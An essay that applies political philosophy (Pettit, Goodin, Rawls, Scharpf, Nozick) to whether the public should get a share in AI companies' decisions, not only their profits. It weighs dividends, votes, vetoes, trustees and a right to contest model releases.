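Seger and colleagues separate four meanings of "democratizing AI." Democratizing use means letting more people use the technology, as Microsoft does when it adds AI to everyday software. Democratizing development means letting more people build it, as when more than 1,000 volunteers helped build the language model BLOOM. Democratizing profits, or benefits, means spreading the money AI makes. Democratizing governance means spreading influence over decisions about the other three.

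The generous company has done much to democratize profits but nothing to democratize governance. Seger and colleagues put governance first because the other three kinds of democratization are not always good. Wide access, for example, is good only when the people it affects would choose it. Only a small circle of researchers would gain much from an AI tool for discovering drugs, and somebody could use the same tool to design poisons. The public might sensibly want few people to use the tool and everyone to have the medicines.

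A company could use a good survey to learn what people would choose and still make every decision itself. Seger and colleagues define legitimacy as acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered. By that definition, no dividend could make a company's power legitimate, but the definition doesn't give people who like the results a reason to care about the process.

### A kind master

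The republican tradition in philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, offers an explanation. It goes back to ancient Rome, and its best-known living defender is Philip Pettit of Princeton. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) restates its central idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people are free only if nobody else has the power to interfere at will in their important choices.

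The standard example is a group of slaves whose master is kind and leaves them alone. If freedom only meant being left alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out, a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would be getting freer. Republicans find that absurd, because the master could pick up the whip at any time. Applied to AI companies, the argument runs as follows:

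1. People are unfree if somebody else can interfere at will in their important choices, even if that never happens.
2. The people who run a leading AI company can interfere at will in the important choices of people outside it.
3. A dividend leaves that power in place.
4. So people outside the company are unfree, however large the dividend, until something limits the power.

The claim about the company's power needs the most support. For Pettit, interference includes removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An AI company could cut off a business that depends on its model, or adjust the model's answers so that voters misunderstand a proposed law. The generous company could also threaten to stop the dividend. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or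 deference. A family of four that lives on $40,000 a year from the company would have good reason to keep quiet about a data center the company wants to build next door.

Job losses fit the argument less well. A translator whose customers switch to a chatbot has lost income, but nobody has singled that translator out. Pettit says when a new technology makes hard-earned skills worthless, there may be no one to blame. The complaint is against the state, because it can put things right with welfare laws.

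Money is therefore part of the republican remedy. People with no income may have to accept whatever terms an employer offers, and some republicans favor an unconditional basic income for that reason. A payment makes a household more independent if courts will enforce it, but less independent if a company can stop it. The Anthropic founders' "voluntary, revocable" pledges are of the second kind. Joseph Priestley, an English writer, described the same problem in 1769, when Britain still taxed its American colonies lightly. He wrote that a government that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last.

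Non-domination does not require a seat on the company's board. Pettit thinks good laws are enough to protect people from domination by other private parties. A licensing law and a court that enforced it could prevent the generous company from dominating people, provided that citizens controlled the government that wrote the law.

Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to control power. Some think it is enough that rules known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. Others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves, at least indirectly. Pettit illustrates this view with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he is not her master, because he is following her instructions. Anthropic's trustees also hold power for other people's benefit, but the public did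 not give them that power and cannot change their instructions. The trustees do better under the first, looser standard, if the rules are public and hard for the founders and employees to set aside.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose 2023 book Pettit is answering, thinks the real wrong is inferiority, in which one person ranks below another. As Pettit reads this view, powerful people can avoid the wrong by declining to use or welcome their power, so Kolodny might have little objection to the generous company if its founders were modest. Pettit replies that goodwill is not enough, using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora, and he cannot solve her problem by being nice. Goodwill is even less reliable in a company than in a marriage, because a sale of shares can put someone else in charge.

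### Who counts as affected?

The generous company's decisions affect people who have never depended on it. Another argument for a share in decisions rests on the intuition, stated by Warren (2017) in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, that people should want a say in whatever significantly affects their lives. By this argument, nearly everyone should have a say in the release of a powerful AI model, because it affects nearly everyone. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and note that many of its current defenders apply it to companies as well as governments.

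In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin found a problem with the rule that only people actually affected by a decision may vote on it. Nobody can know who those people are until the vote is over. Suppose an AI company's directors are deciding whether to release a model now or give its testers the three more months they want. If they release it, some translators will lose work, and if they wait, some patients will get a new medicine three months late. Under the rule, the translators are entitled to vote only if the decision is to release, and the patients only if it is to wait.

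Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That means everyone, because any dollar or hour could be used to help somebody else instead. As Lagerspetz (2015) recounts in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Goodin concluded that in principle the world should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere." He admitted that this was impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that come close.

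Lagerspetz doubts that the principle can identify them. A national vote is not necessarily the next best thing if a world vote is impossible. Under Sanders's bill, a commission that answers to American politicians would vote half the shares of companies whose products affect people everywhere, and those people might be no better off than if the founders decided.

Including too many people is also a danger. If a decision matters to 1,000 people and a million others can vote on it, the 1,000 no longer govern themselves. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake would vote randomly and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that real voters act on prejudice and mistaken ideas of their interests. A public dividend makes the problem worse because it gives every recipient a financial interest in a data center that only its neighbors have to live beside.

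The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection, denying that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will affect all four, but the decision is hers, and it would be absurd for the five of them to vote on it.

One reply is to narrow the all-affected principle. Some versions count only especially important interests. Others give a vote only to people bound by a government's laws, but Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of that rule and suggest folding it into the broader principle. The rule would also fit AI companies poorly, because they can change people's lives as much as a law does without giving them orders. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, consider giving more weight to the votes of people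 with more at stake, but a data center's neighbors and the AI company would disagree about the weights.

Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a warning. If a decision badly harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong and somebody should investigate. Releasing a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would warrant such a warning, while raising the price of a subscription would not. They also point out that a vote is only one kind of influence. People can speak at a hearing, protest or join a union, and the law can require decision makers to consider them. A public benefit corporation's duty to weigh the interests of people it affects is a weak form of this legal requirement, especially because those people cannot sue to enforce it.

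### Spreading ownership at the start

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that it matters who owns companies even when taxes and benefits redistribute generously. He contrasted welfare-state capitalism, in which a small class owns most of the productive property and the government redistributes some of the income afterward, with property-owning democracy, in which many people own capital and have valuable skills from the start. He took the latter term from the economist James Meade.

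Rawls preferred wide ownership because people who control the economy also tend to control politics. Yearly payments don't change who controls the economy. A windfall clause is an extreme case of sharing money only after it has been earned, since a company can earn 1 percent of everything the world produces before it has to give up a large share. Our generous company also shares money only after earning it, and its founders could spend whatever they kept on lobbying and elections.

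Anthropic's proposal to put AI stock in individual accounts is closer to what Rawls wanted, but Rawls's argument depends on ownership bringing control, and AI companies have separated the two. Even if Anthropic sold stock to every household in America, the founders' single share would still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote. Spreading ownership would shift political power only if the shares had votes, or if the accounts held enough money to make people independent. A $6 yearly dividend from 5 percent of OpenAI would not give people votes or make them independent.

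Under Sanders's bill, a fund's seven commissioners would vote half the stock of every large AI company. Rawls thought that a form of socialism could also be just, as long as firms competed and power was widely shared. That condition would be hard to meet if seven people held so many votes.

Rawls's reasoning does not directly support giving people a say in company decisions either. If the worry is that rich owners will buy political influence, strict limits on political spending would deal with part of it. Rawls was also writing about the citizens of a single society, so his argument does little to support the claims of people in other countries.

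### Money without leverage

Many people would gladly give up any say in an AI company for $10,000 a year. The practical argument for a share in decisions is meant for them, because it warns that they may not keep the money. Two works from 2025 make versions of it: Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

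1. Governments and companies look after people largely because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Advanced AI could supply the work, the revenue and even the police.
3. People whom nobody needs cannot make the powerful keep a promise.
4. So a dividend is safe only while its recipients have some other hold over whoever pays it.

Most of the evidence comes from countries that live on oil and other natural resources, whose governments can manage without taxing their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

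Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research the essay cites, attribute the difference to how much rulers had to fear from their people. A credible threat of revolt pushed Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. This supports the claim that leverage secures the money, but it also shows that people can have leverage without a vote.

Norway did better than either, and its public fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. According to another study the essay cites, most countries become less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies beforehand tend not to. People who want some control over AI companies should therefore get it before the windfall arrives, while the companies still need workers, customers and permits.

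The right to vote does not guarantee people their payments, as Alaska's cuts to its Permanent Fund dividend showed. A share in decisions protects people better against rulers who ignore them than against fellow voters with other priorities.

The practical argument also casts doubt on voting. A vote is a kind of promise too, and if governments no longer need their citizens, it is unclear what would make them respect it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while people lost their real influence, with politicians relying on AI systems to draft and interpret laws. They also warn that if the government hands out the wealth from AI, citizens will come to depend on it, which gives it economic leverage over them. Shares may not be safe either. They cite an essay in which Beren Millidge notes that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting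 in a strong position.

So the argument supports acting early more clearly than any one kind of power. It also supports spreading powers among courts, legislatures, unions and shareholders, because they would then be harder to take away all at once. *The Intelligence Curse* mainly proposes keeping people economically useful by building technology that helps them instead of replacing them.

The prediction may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Tax revenue offers one way to check the prediction. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies approached 30 percent of revenue elsewhere, governments would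 have started to depend more on those companies and less on workers.

### Power that gets results

People already accept a good deal of power that they never voted on. Few voters want to elect the officials who set interest rates, for example. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained this by distinguishing two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what people want, usually through elections, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve problems people share.

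Scharpf did not think good results could justify every kind of power. Institutions also had to prevent abuse, and their decisions had to serve interests that people had in common. A defender of the generous company could say that it has output legitimacy because it pays everyone and its models are safe, but only some of its decisions meet the second condition. Preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons serves a common interest, while putting translators out of work so that their customers save money benefits some people at others' expense.

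Somebody also has to judge the results. A public benefit corporation's board sets its own goals and assesses its own performance, and outsiders cannot check a safety record they are not allowed to see. The comparison with a central bank is weak for a similar reason. Elected politicians choose a central bank's leaders and can rewrite the law it operates under, but nobody authorized the founders of an AI company to govern.

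Abiri makes this objection to AI companies generally and is skeptical of those that imitate public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, with its charter and written rulings, can make the way Meta removes posts more acceptable, but it can't justify Meta having that power. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) applies the point to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Publishing the rules makes them transparent but gives the public no authority over them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades AI governance on a four-step scale, gives its lowest grade for legitimacy to private actors that exercise government-like power without democratic authorization or accountability to the people affected.

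The generous company would fail on that scale whatever its results, so the scale assumes the answer that Scharpf's defenders dispute. But Abiri's own definition rests on belief, so a company that most people trust may already meet it. That belief would probably last until the company's first unpopular decision, when people looked for a way to object and found none.

The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further than Scharpf. He argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to power over others for its own sake. The right procedure is whichever one produces the best results for people's lives in the long run. On this view, an AI company should have no outside check if it would do more good without one.

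It is unclear from the evidence whether outside checks help. German worker directors had little measurable effect, and outsiders don't know whether the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested prevented any harm. But no AI company has run without effective checks for long enough to prove that such checks are unnecessary, and a mistake with a powerful model might be impossible to undo. Even someone who cares only about results should therefore want a reliable way to remove decision makers who turn out to be reckless or wrong.

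A share in decisions need not mean an equal vote. Arneson's reasoning would favor someone like Paul Christiano, who can read a technical safety report, over a popular candidate who can't. The weak point in this reasoning is that somebody still has to choose the experts and notice when they fail.

### Consent and fair dealing

Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is the classic defense of the view that owners don't have to share control or proceeds. Nozick argues that people who acquire property fairly and trade it voluntarily may use it as they like, as long as they respect other people's rights. The founder of the 100-share company built it, investors chose to buy in, employees chose to work there and customers chose the product. On this view, the founder owes outsiders neither a vote nor a dividend, and the generous company is giving away $3.4 trillion a year that it could keep.

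This argument rules out compulsory sharing of money as well as decisions, so it does not support offering people a dividend instead of a vote. It also relies on consent, and the bystanders Anthropic had in mind when it created its Trust never gave any. Nozick accepted that a community may forbid activities that put others at serious risk, provided it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. A law requiring a company to finish its safety tests could therefore be fair even on his terms.

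Nozick also required that people acquire their property fairly. If training AI models on the public's writing without permission was unjust, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz believe, his theory would call for compensating the people the companies wronged. This is the best argument for sharing money alone, because compensation for past use doesn't require a say in future decisions. But it would justify one settlement with the people who wrote the material, not a permanent dividend for everyone.

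### The danger of a public veto

A government will often exercise the public's share in decisions, and governments already have armies, police and the power to tax. An official who can also veto AI releases can trade approval for favors or use the veto to dictate what a company does, as happened with US Steel's Granite City mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roman republicans called domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*. Moving power from a company to a president may only replace *dominium* with *imperium*.

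Private control at least keeps AI companies separate from the government. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that if a single actor controlled advanced AI and became corrupt, people would have "no recourse." Under Sanders's bill, a president who could dismiss commissioners at will might influence every large AI company. Abiri, who wants public institutions to govern AI, says that a company's constitution, however principled, cannot restrain a state.

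Kolodny raises a version of this worry that applies even to a perfect democracy. If the people together are strong enough to control the government, they are strong enough to dominate any one citizen, and nobody is left to control them. Pettit replies that the public can only carry out the plans its institutions give it, such as voting in an election or challenging a law in court. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road work together to avoid collisions, but the rules contain no plan for attacking cyclists.

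The reply is less convincing when a party or a popular leader can give voters a new plan, but it is still useful for designing a public share in AI decisions. A president with a broad veto can use it for almost any purpose. A panel that can only delay a model that has failed a published test has far fewer ways to punish a critic or help a friend. Belgium's golden shares were upheld because they covered a short list of decisions, required stated reasons and allowed appeal to a court, and these conditions also limit abuse. The danger of abuse is a good reason to keep the share narrow and away from officials who control much else, but it does not justify leaving the founders unchecked.

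### What kind of share would be enough

Nozick told a story about a slave whose situation improves step by step. The master becomes kinder, then lets the slave work elsewhere for part of the week, and later hands control to the other 10,000 slaves, who decide everything by vote. Finally, they let this slave vote too, though that vote matters only in a tie. Nozick asked at which step the person stopped being a slave.

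The story is a problem for anyone who thinks that a vote alone makes power legitimate. An American whose government voted half of Anthropic's shares would have about as much personal influence as Nozick's slave. Pettit answers that people need more than a vote. Some choices must be off limits to the majority, and the losers must have good reason to see a decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. In his example, people who learn that the government will build a prison near their homes can accept the decision, even while protesting it, if the process treated them as equals and would have reached the same result without anyone wishing them harm.

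Each kind of share gives people a different hold over a company, and each has appeared somewhere among the eight arrangements or around them.

| Kind of share | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | OpenAI's staff threatening to leave in 2023 | Bystanders have nothing to leave |
| Vote | The stock in Sanders's proposed fund | Each person's influence is tiny, and foreigners have none |
| Veto | The US Steel golden share | One holder can turn it into an order |
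| Representative | Anthropic's trustees | The public cannot choose or remove them |
| Right to contest | Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board | It covers single posts, not the company's main decisions |

Being able to leave is enough for many ordinary decisions. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's manner can use another one, and the company does not owe that customer a vote. This does not work for the decisions that matter most in this debate, because nobody can opt out of the effects of a dangerous model that other people use.

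A right to contest fits those decisions better. Pettit pairs it with the power to choose officials, since people need some way to object between elections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want decision makers to give reasons the public can debate, everyone to have an equal chance to object, and an impartial body to hear the objections. Abiri adds published deadlines, access to information for reviewers, and remedies that can change the rules as well as the individual decision.

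Suppose the generous company had to publish its test results 60 days before releasing a powerful model. Anyone who could point to a serious risk could object, and the company would have to respond. An independent reviewer could delay the release until the tests were finished. The reviewer would have no power over prices, hiring or the model's answers about politics, and would answer to a legislature that could replace it. The testers who want three more months could make their case through this process.

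This would answer the republican complaint about uncontrolled power better than any dividend could. It would provide the protection against abuse that Scharpf wanted, and it could fit Nozick's theory as a rule about dangerous activities. It would not satisfy Rawls, because the founders would be as rich and as politically influential as before. It also would not protect the dividend, which would need its own law or enforceable contract.

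Companies could hand over decisions gradually. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes milestones for organizations moving toward democratic control of AI. The citizens' panels that developers have run so far would be early steps.

A right to contest also covers more people than a vote does, because an independent reviewer could hear objections from anywhere. Someone in Nairobi could submit evidence that a model was about to make fraud in Kenya much easier, and the company would have to answer it. But if the reviewer rejected good evidence from Kenya year after year, only American legislators could replace the reviewer, and Kenyans do not elect them.
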